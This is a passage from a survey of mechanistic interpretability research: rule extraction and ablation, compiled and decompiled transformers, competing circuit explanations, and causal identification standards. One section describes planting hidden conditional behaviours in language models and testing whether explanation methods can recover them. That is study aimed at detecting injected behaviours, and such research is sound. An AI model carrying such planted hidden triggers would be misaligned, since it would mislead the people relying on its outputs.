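The number of channels with a rule also depends on the replacement value, as in other circuit tests. The main experiments used each channel's average for the relevant position in the answer. When the replacement was instead the observed activation closest to the channel's overall average, the number in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50.

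### How much the initial rules help

Sovrano and colleagues tested the initial rules by shuffling the success and failure labels before fitting, which made the rules deliberately wrong. Starting from these rules, the search ended with 124 channels whose anchored rules passed on held-out data, compared with 399 when it started from properly fitted rules. These totals combine arithmetic with the paper's other main task, so they do not show the effect for arithmetic alone.

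Wrong initial rules seem to reduce the number of anchored rules the search finds more than they reduce the quality of those rules. With properly fitted initial rules, the software produced an anchored rule for 1,486 channels, of which 27 per cent passed. With wrong initial rules, it produced one for only 242 channels, but 51 per cent of those passed.

The search can also do fairly well without any initial rule. The software ended with 342 passing channels when it grouped problems by the similarity of the model's activations, compared with 258 when it kept the fitted rules but tested them on randomly selected problems. Choosing varied test problems therefore mattered more than starting with a rule, although using both gave the best result.

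The ablations also located the most important channels in different layers from the gradient-based estimates used to shortlist candidates. For Qwen2-7B, the estimates put 37 of the top 50 channels in the last feed-forward layer and none in the fourth or fifth, whereas the ablations put 42 of the 50 strongest channels in those two early layers. Sovrano and colleagues explain that the estimates favour channels close to the output, while ablation identifies channels that the model can't do without. Nikankin and colleagues had concentrated on later layers, where the correct answer first becomes readable, so they would not have examined similar early channels. The difference between the studies may also reflect their different models and units.

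### Predicting failures and the effects of interventions

Nikankin and colleagues used readable rules to describe what many neurons in Llama3-8B respond to, but the rules alone did not predict which problems the model would get wrong. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average. But the neurons' total effect in favour of the right answer was slightly greater on the problems that the model solved. The label "first number is even" omits the strength of the neuron's effect and the fact that the neuron does not respond to some even numbers.

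An ablation measures the strength directly, but only for the problems tested. An anchored rule extends the result to new problems by predicting, from a problem's text, whether removing a particular channel will change the outcome. Neither a surrogate fitted to the model's answers nor a list of important channels can do this. The rule therefore offers foresight in Nguyen's sense and identifies a component whose causal role researchers have tested.

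However, the prediction is about what happens when the channel is damaged, and that could have more than one explanation. A rule such as "the result is between 175 and 200" might hold because the channel promotes those results, or because the model only just gets those problems right and almost any disturbance would flip its answers. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers found that damaging different influential channels often flips many of the same answers. Comparing each channel's rule with the answers flipped by damaging other channels of similar strength would help to separate the two explanations.

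A stricter test would use the rule to set the channel's value and check whether the model still calculates correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with their fitted waves in GPT-J. This test would not work for an anchored rule, because the rule predicts only whether an answer will flip, not what value the channel should have.

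## Tests on models whose true rule is known

Researchers don't know the procedure GPT-J uses to add 36 and 59, which is partly why the two accounts of arithmetic remain in dispute. If they put a rule into a model themselves, they can check an explanation against that rule and reject it if it is wrong, even if it matches the model's outputs. A method that fails on such a model is unlikely to be reliable on others, but success is evidence that it works on ordinary models only to the extent that the test model resembles them.

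### Planting a rule in a language model

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules in five language models and tried to recover them from the models' answers alone. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each model had to explain topics related to climate, health and gender equality, from 4,179 topics for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller Llama.

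Methods for extracting rules usually need numbers, so Sovrano had each model rate every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or technically complicated it is. Software then measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of each answer. The model also scored the answers for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

The planted rules came in three sets. In the simplest, topics that scored 4 or less for commonality got a one-sentence answer, and the rest got several paragraphs. The second set combined conditions: topics that scored at most 2 for commonality and at least 3 for positivity got a long answer, with a negative slant if positivity was 4 or more. The third set kept these rules and added convoluted wording for topics that scored 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity, a condition that no single range of scores can express. Pairing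 each condition with each output it should affect gives 14 rules to find in each model.

Sovrano left the models' weights unchanged and used separate software to look up a topic's ratings and add an instruction to the prompt whenever the condition held. The model never had to apply the condition itself, so the experiment tests whether a method can recover a known link between topics and answers, but doesn't test claims about the model's internals. The test also favoured the methods, because they received the same 11 ratings that the software used to trigger the instructions.

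Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, which MechaRule uses for its initial rules, extends an older one called RuleFit. RuleFit trains many small decision trees to predict an output such as length, turns each path through a tree into a candidate rule, and discards most of the candidates with a regression that sets their weights to zero. RuleSHAP first estimates how much each property contributes to the output. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a property over the different orders in which one could add them all. It then favours the important properties twice, when it builds the trees and when it selects rules by minimising

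½ Σₙ (vₙ − Σⱼ xₙⱼ wⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

Here vₙ is the output for topic n, xₙⱼ is 1 if rule j applies to that topic and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the rule's weight. The second sum penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smaller when ρⱼ, the average importance of the rule's properties, is high. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

### The right rule and the right inputs

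Sovrano counted a planted rule as recovered only if the extracted rule had the same conditions, thresholds and affected output. Each of the five models had 14 planted rules. RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first in 40 of the 70 cases (57 per cent), RuleFit in 22 (31 per cent) and a decision tree in none. RuleSHAP did best on GPT-4o, where it found 11 of the 14, and worst on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it found 5. Most of the misses had only one condition or threshold wrong. But RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so someone who didn't already know the planted rules would have little chance of noticing a correct one far down the list.

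A second score measured how closely the topics covered by the top-ranked rule matched those that triggered the planted rule. The median Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit, so the two methods identified the affected topics almost equally well, although RuleSHAP found nearly twice as many exact rules.

Suppose, for example, that a planted rule applies to the 200 topics out of 1,000 that are both uncommon and positive. An extracted rule mentions only "uncommon" and applies to those 200 and 60 others. Its coefficient is 0.84, although it leaves out half of the condition and gives the wrong prediction for every uncommon and unpleasant topic, such as a rare disease.

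RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit also depends heavily on the eight of the 14 rules that concern a judge model's scores, which Sovrano treats as supplementary. On the other six rules the lead is much smaller, with RuleSHAP ranking the exact rule first in 22 of 30 cases and RuleFit in 17.

Sovrano concludes that rules are harder to recover as they become more complex. RuleSHAP's average recovery rates were 67 per cent for single conditions, 72 per cent for combined conditions and 40 per cent for the third set, so only the last step shows a decline. Even the 40 per cent may overstate how well the method handles disconnected conditions, because the third set includes rules carried over from the second. For example, the top rule for answer length in GPT-4o under the third set was simply that uncommon, positive topics get longer answers.

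### Transformers compiled from programs

To check an explanation of a model's internals, researchers need a model whose parts have known roles. They can make one by writing a program and translating it into model weights. In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" compares each position with other positions, as an attention head's queries and keys do. "Aggregate" collects values from the selected positions, and element-wise operations process one position at a time, as feed-forward layers do.

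This simplified program copies a list in which no item occurs twice:

```
previous = aggregate(select(key position = query position - 1), token)
next     = aggregate(select(key previous = query token), token)
output next
```

Suppose the text so far is "14 23 6 9", a separator, and then "14 23". The first line stores at each position the token just before it, so the position of "6" holds "23". At the second "23", the second line selects the position that holds "23" and retrieves its token, "6", which is the correct continuation. Two attention heads in successive layers can carry out these two lines, and together they work the same way as an induction head. A complete program also needs instructions for starting and stopping.

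Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the compiler assigns a role to each part, researchers can check a circuit-finding method's output against the true circuit. If the program uses 10 connections and the method returns 12, of which nine are correct, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall 90 per cent. For methods that rank connections, researchers can instead calculate the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. This probability is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. These measures avoid the problem that Geng and colleagues identified in the circuit faithfulness score, which is higher for circuits that tolerate replaced signals.

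The parts of a compiled model, however, do nothing but run the program, whereas the parts of a trained model often serve several purposes at once. InterpBench, a collection of test models that Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to be more realistic. The researchers train each network to follow a chosen program. During training, they swap internal values between two inputs and adjust the weights until the output changes as the program requires. They also train the parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting models have known circuits, but their weights are more like those of ordinary networks. One of the models performs indirect object identification.

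This training also suppresses any mechanism outside the intended circuit, so these models have nothing like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A method could therefore find every connection in these models and still miss parallel mechanisms in a real language model.

### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Several researchers have tried to turn Tracr's compiled models back into RASP programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to do the same with transformers trained in the usual way, each on a single task. They knew each task's rule but not how the model carried it out, so they had to check each recovered program against the model itself. The models had one, two or four layers and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. The researchers trained them on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences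 of up to 150.

The first step is to rewrite the whole model in a dialect called D-RASP. Each route that information can take through the attention heads becomes a separate variable, expressed in terms of tokens and positions rather than directions in the running vector. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each of the model's rescaling steps (layer normalisation). But it can be very long. A model with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616.

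The software then removes lines that have little effect on the model's predictions and, where possible, replaces tables of numbers with simple operations such as "same token" or "previous position". Huang and colleagues count the resulting program as a success if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the model at every position that counted in training. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line and 16-million-line translations both shrank to the same three lines, which calculate each symbol's share of the text and output the symbol with the largest share.

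Another program gives a counting rule for a whole model rather than a single head. It handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages over all the tokens so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and a marker that appears once at the start. Comparing the other shares with the marker's share recovers the counts. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, so one bracket is still open. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are.

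The method recovered programs for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). The algorithmic tasks it failed on were parity (whether a string contains an even number of ones), binary addition, and copying a string with repeated symbols. For each task, Huang and colleagues had trained models with many settings and kept the one that did best on long sequences, so these figures do not measure the success rate for a typical model. When they trained ten models on a counting task from different random starting points, they could recover a program from only one.

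On six tasks, no model handled longer sequences reliably, and decompilation produced no program for any of them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models rather than the method, because a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably does not contain a short general program. This is plausible, but it does not explain why decompilation also failed on five formal languages where the model did generalise. For example, the method worked for brackets nested to depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, although the depth-3 model made no errors at any tested length. In that model, a linear operation could not replace the rescaling steps. The model may run a similar program in a form that the method cannot translate. Huang and colleagues accept that this can happen and call it uncommon, but the method failed on five of the 14 models that generalised, so it could be more common than they suggest.

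Repeated training also showed an advantage of programs over circuits. Ten models trained to find the most frequent symbol had seven different sets of remaining connections, but all ten yielded the same program. Comparing their connections would have suggested that several models worked differently.

### Transformers built for extraction

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a new architecture, the Discrete Transformer, to make programs easier to recover. Each position holds a list of separate numbers instead of a vector in which features can overlap. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each feed-forward unit normally computes a new number from two existing ones. At the start of training, each head and unit uses a soft mixture of many options, which gradually narrows to a single selection.

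After training, software checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back, or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. It also searches for a formula that matches each feed-forward unit, then combines the pieces into a Python program. For a task that asks whether the current bit x differs from the previous bit z, the program simplifies to

y = x + z − 2xz

which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

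Zhang and colleagues tested models with one or two layers on 29 tasks, mostly with sequences of ten numbers. The extracted programs scored 100 per cent on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Among the other four, they scored 99 per cent on binary addition, 98 per cent on balanced brackets, 67 per cent on a task involving division by three and only 2 per cent on a physics task about magnetism. On the five tasks with continuous answers, such as the height of a falling object, the typical error was below 0.01. The percentages measure whether the program solves the task, so a low score could also mean that the network never learned it.

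The success rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules need more than basic mathematical operations. The architecture also has to suit the task. The model failed to determine the parity of three bits when each feed-forward unit had two inputs, but succeeded when each had three.

Another experiment compared two models that found the larger of two numbers. The first had feed-forward units and used one to compute the answer. The second was trained without such units, and an attention head learned to select the larger number and copy it. Both models gave the right answer, so knowing the rule of a task does not reveal the mechanism, even in a network this small.

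### From one task to general text

Each of these models learned a single task that has a short solution. A language model has to learn grammar, facts, styles and many procedures at once, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express all of that. Much of what it learns may have no short rule. For example, a program can sort any list with a few lines of code, but to give the capitals of countries it needs a separate entry for each one.

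Scale is also a practical problem. By Huang and colleagues' formula, the initial translation of GPT-2 small would be about 6 × 10³² lines long, though this simple calculation ignores other differences between the models. Their software prunes in stages and never writes out the full program, but they have not tried it on a model of that size. The tables of token pairs would also grow, from about 22,500 entries for the roughly 150 tokens in their sorting task to billions.

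Huang and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, because they occur in real language models and match the copying program. To find out whether other such programs exist, researchers would have to extract them from a model that uses the same components for many other purposes.

### Networks written as programs

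In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) compared a network with programs extracted from its weights, under very special conditions. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

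The network was readable because Astra had written it as a program. Astra set only about 4 per cent of the weights, and made many of those so large that the units switched fully on or off. Some units track the ball's direction, others predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on other games in the usual way and gave them to Astra, it reliably recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked. Astra also wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no obvious short program, and these were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network.

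These preliminary results date from November 2026 and come from a three-day project with few runs per experiment. The networks play games or classify images and are not language models. They could still help test interpretability methods, because their creator can describe the purpose of every unit. However, Goworek and colleagues caution that their relevance to normally trained networks has not yet been established.

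### When familiar inputs run out

Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, with smaller weights and less abrupt switches. The rules extracted from it are exact only for positions that can occur in a real game. In other positions, its units can take intermediate values that the rules do not describe. This hardly matters in Breakout, but a language model often receives prompts unlike those on which researchers tested an explanation.

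In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on languages of nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal vectors by keeping only the main directions of variation or by grouping similar vectors. They compared the simplified models' predictions with those of the originals. The predictions agreed more often on strings like those used in training than on strings with new structures or deeper nesting. They found similar gaps in models that complete computer code. In some cases, the original model handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified one did not, so the simplification had removed part of what allowed the model to generalise.

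A simplified model can lose such information and still agree with the original on almost all familiar inputs. Suppose that 1 per cent of the brackets in ordinary test strings are more than five levels deep, and that one direction in the model's activations matters only for those brackets. Removing that direction can reduce agreement on the ordinary strings by at most one percentage point. On a test containing only brackets that deep, the simplified model could disagree with the original every time.

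Huang and colleagues had a related problem with six models that were almost perfect on sequences of up to 50 tokens but did much worse on longer ones. Five of them got every sequence of more than 100 tokens wrong. When the researchers required simplified versions to match the models only on sequences of up to 50 tokens, three of the six became suitable for decompilation. But the simplified versions no longer matched the models on longer sequences, so programs extracted from them could not explain why the models failed there.

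Testing on held-out data does not usually reveal such gaps, because researchers tend to draw it from the same source as the rest of their data, as Nguyen did for his n-gram rules. Sovrano also extracted rules from Llama 3.1 8B without planting any behaviour, and the rules correctly predicted whether a property of the output, such as length, would go up or down on at least 96 per cent of held-out topics. Those topics came from the same pool of climate, health and gender questions, so the result does not show whether the rules would hold for a request to write a poem or fix code.

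## Whether one explanation is uniquely right, and how short it can be

Testing an explanation on more varied inputs can show that it is wrong, but several explanations may fit every input equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests of circuits. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Nearly every network had many explanations that passed, and the larger networks often had hundreds of thousands.

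### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce it in several ways, including:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right output for all four inputs, so outputs alone can't show which of them a network uses, if it uses either. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then searched for explanations using the two methods common in circuit research.

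One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Researchers ran every possible subset of a network's neurons and connections on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. They accepted a reading if the gates' outputs, computed layer by layer, always matched the neurons' values.

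Two readings can both pass, as in this invented example. Two neurons in the second hidden layer have the values below, and the network outputs 1 when their sum is above 2.5.

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If any value above 0.5 counts as "on", neuron 1 computes "A or B", neuron 2 computes "not both", and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. If the cut-off is 2, neuron 1 computes "A and not B", neuron 2 computes "B and not A", and the output is 1 when either is on. These readings correspond to the two formulas, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. In the real network, the 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

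The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested the two above. For each of these two, they searched for groups of neurons that could represent the formula's intermediate steps. They checked each match by patching in a group's activations from another input, making the same change in the formula, and comparing the outputs. The outputs always agreed for 159 matches, including matches for both formulas.

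Patching would show which reading of the invented example is right. If A = 1 and B = 0, and we replace neuron 1's value with the value it has when A = 1 and B = 1, the sum becomes 2 and the network outputs 0. The second reading correctly predicts this because "A and not B" becomes false, while the first predicts 1 because "A or B" is still true. The same argument works whenever both formulas are assigned to the same two groups of neurons, so the matches in the real network presumably use at least partly different groups. The network may therefore contain both mechanisms, much as GPT-2 small has backup name movers.

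The totals also overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count a working circuit with one superfluous neuron as a new circuit. But their search left out readings that spread a gate over several neurons, so the totals may also miss some explanations. Two different algorithms still passed a strict causal test on the same network, so the test does not guarantee a unique explanation.

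### Larger networks and more tasks

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which the searches found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a group of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

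Training a network on more logic gates at once had the opposite effect, reducing the number of explanations up to four gates, after which the number did not change significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected the reduction, because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. A large language model has far more neurons than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so we can't infer from these two trends how many explanations one of its behaviours would have.

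They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, but its last few layers, of only three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could therefore be completed in at least that many ways. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be unlike language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

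### Stricter tests and combined tests

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, which includes giving a causal reason why the parts it leaves out don't matter. They also suggest combining several kinds of test, since an explanation that passes all of them is more trustworthy than one that does well on a single score.

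Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, apply such a combination to readable rules. Their models are transformers that receive a table in which some rows have labels, and predict the labels of the other rows. They call a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four conditions:

- its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's
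- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's
- its top answers agree with the model's far more often than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance)
- it survives an intervention that preserves only the components it names

The last condition distinguishes this standard from ordinary agreement. Nguyen's n-gram rules can't be tested this way because they don't name any components.

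For the model TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention the unlabelled row gives each of them in one late layer. This rule met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the model's final vectors for each label and picks the label whose average is nearest. It met the conditions on 43 of the 49. A vote also came closest to describing a third model, Mitra, but it failed because it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model.

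Accuracy alone would not have identified the rule for TabICLv2. The model was 86.4 per cent accurate and the nearest-average rule 85.4 per cent, but two other simple rules applied to the same vectors scored 85.6 and 85.9 per cent. But the rules differ between models. When Biloš and colleagues applied the nearest-average rule to TabPFNv2, accuracy fell by 33 points, although the two models perform about equally well.

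The evidence from interventions is less complete than the fourth condition suggests. When Biloš and colleagues spread the attention in TabPFNv2's late layer evenly over all labelled rows, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent. Because this disables the component the rule names, it shows that the attention pattern is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. A test of sufficiency would keep only the components the rule names and check whether the rule still holds. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that feed-forward layers may also contribute when there are many possible labels. They also say that their rules "are not claims about internal computation", which is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition.

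### One explanation or many

Another reply to Méloux and colleagues is that uniqueness doesn't matter. If two explanations predict what a model will do and show how to change it, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

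*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends a related view called explanatory pluralism, which holds that a network has no single true division into parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step in a mechanism or explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best division for controlling a model's outputs may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

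Pluralism explains why descriptions in terms of heads and in terms of features can both be right. It doesn't remove the difficulty in the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and the level of description fixed. "Neuron 1 computes A or B" and "neuron 1 computes A and not B" are rival claims at the same level, and they predict different results for at least one intervention. A pragmatist who wants to control the network needs to know which prediction is right.

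Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite side in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of internal computations on its learned representations. They call the idealised version of this the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. A mechanistic explanation should therefore be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe causes step by step, and be falsifiable.

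Their definition of faithfulness follows from this. An explanation is more faithful the more closely its intermediate values for each layer match the model's actual activations. In the invented XOR example, suppose each label assigns a neuron one value for "on" and one for "off", chosen to fit as well as possible. The labels "A and not B" and "B and not A" then have a total squared error of 1.3 across the two neurons, compared with 5.3 for the other pair, so the more faithful pair is also the one that survived patching.

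Even if each network has exactly one ur-explanation, researchers may not have enough evidence to recognise it. The XOR result and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim could both be correct, because the result concerns what the tests can distinguish and the claim concerns what exists in the network. Their definition also doesn't specify how to translate words such as "or" into activations. Like agreement, the definition needs to be combined with a compactness requirement, since a complete list of the activations would match perfectly.

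### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence supports a single conclusion. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where someone who claims that a policy caused an effect has to explain why the data rule out other causes. Their slogan is "validation is not identification", meaning that a high score shows what happened when the researchers intervened, but the conclusion about the mechanism also depends on assumptions that the score does not test.

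One such assumption in patching is that the intervention doesn't activate a normally dormant route. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues patched the direction that seemed to encode a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the result did not show that the feature direction was responsible. A common assumption about sparse autoencoders is that the dictionary recovers the model's true units. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Changing a feature's strength can still show that the feature affects the output, but not that it is a basic unit.

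Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit. In the first part, one person read 10 papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, and eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score instead. In the second part, two people rated 30 papers. None had such a section, and 19 to 26 substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled. One author also rechecked 20 of the 30.

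The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The raters saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the body of a paper contained a section on assumptions. Evidence about full texts comes only from the 10 papers. The two raters also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu concede that their samples can't establish how common the problem is.

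They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways. Lin and Liu complain that the original study never engaged with the second concern. This is somewhat unfair, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and devised a completeness test because of them, but they did not present these concerns as assumptions their conclusion depended on.

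Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and that it is too early for such formality. Lin and Liu answer that the requirement applies only to papers that make causal claims, and that authors may use any causal framework. They accept that the lists could become boilerplate unless reviewers examine them.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states the condition for a unique answer more precisely. Researchers have to group together the changes to a model that their measurements cannot distinguish. They can then claim to have identified the group, but not any particular change within it. Clearer reporting would also help to settle disputes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were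 partly right, but that their methods were too inconsistent to compare.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Researchers may be able to tell that two models work the same way without first agreeing on a description of either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so the study samples them by altering parts of a model that lie outside its circuit. Since those parts don't matter for the task, each altered copy should have the same interpretation as the original.

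The method then compares activations. If two models share an interpretation, an altered copy of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second. Each round makes this comparison once in each direction, and the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is how often the copy was closer to its own original. Over 10 rounds there are 20 comparisons. If the copy is closer to its original every time, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If it is closer 12 times, s/n is 1.2 and the score is 0.8.

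The researchers first tried the method on transformers with known algorithms. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 models from each program. Models made from the same program scored high with each other. Models made from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with models made from counting programs.

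They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 3 billion weights on the task of choosing between two names. Earlier research had found one circuit across the Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. If this pattern holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a large one. However, two pairings of a Pythia model with a GPT-2 model scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

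The method needs an existing circuit to determine which parts are safe to alter, so any mistakes in the circuit carry over to the results. It also doesn't reduce the number of explanations that fit each model, so two models could score high because the same set of rival explanations fits both.

### What transformers can represent and what they learn

A mathematical proof can establish that a mechanism is possible without showing that any trained model uses it. Svete and Cotterell proved that transformers can reproduce any n-gram model by giving three ways to build such a transformer. A transformer can predict from the last three tokens by using three heads in one layer, each attending to one of the tokens. It can also use three layers with one head each, which pass the tokens forward one position at a time. A single head in a single layer is enough if the transformer has less standard components.

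Svete and Cotterell conclude from these designs that there is no standard way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model by looking at individual components. A researcher who looked only for three heads with fixed positions would miss the other two designs.

The proofs also assume unusual transformers. Their attention can ignore a token completely, whereas ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight. In the first two designs, the final vector needs a separate entry for every possible context, or 125 trillion entries for contexts of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Svete and Cotterell say they aren't suggesting that real models use these mechanisms.

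Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested what transformers learn in practice in a follow-up paper, *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* They generated text from random n-gram models, trained transformers on it, and measured the distance between the learned and true probabilities, with 0 meaning identical. When each context had its own arbitrary probabilities, counting methods worked better than transformers. For contexts of five symbols from an alphabet of 16, the distance was 50 for the best counting method and 86 for the transformers.

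The result changed when similar contexts had similar continuations, as "the tired dog" and "the sleepy dog" do in English. For contexts of seven symbols from an alphabet of 256, the transformers' distance was 17, compared with 68 for counting. A simple neural network that looks only at the last few symbols did better still, at 9. So transformers can represent any table of n-gram probabilities but learn some much more easily than others. Natural language has a lot of this shared structure, so these results don't rule out n-gram mechanisms in language models.

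### Better explanations and shorter proofs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, someone understands a series of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict what comes next. The description also has to make sense to a person, since a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, because such descriptions exist. They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. They also accept that in some cases a network may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

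In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this kind of understanding. They used explanations of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. A good explanation should either shorten the proof, by removing cases that would otherwise need checking, or raise the bound.

They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so with the numbers 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 receives 3.4/6.4 of the attention, or about 53 per cent. If the other numbers are much smaller, the largest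 receives nearly all the attention.

The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding of the model, but each number added to the list makes the proof 64 times longer. A shorter proof relies on the model's output combining only a few simple paths. If the model is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. For example, the proof covers [12, 40, 7, 30] by checking inputs such as [12, 40, 12, 30] and [7, 40, 7, 30]. The shortest proofs also use the account of what the head does. Since attention depends mainly on the size of a number, they can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case among them.

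| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations | Unexplained dimensions |
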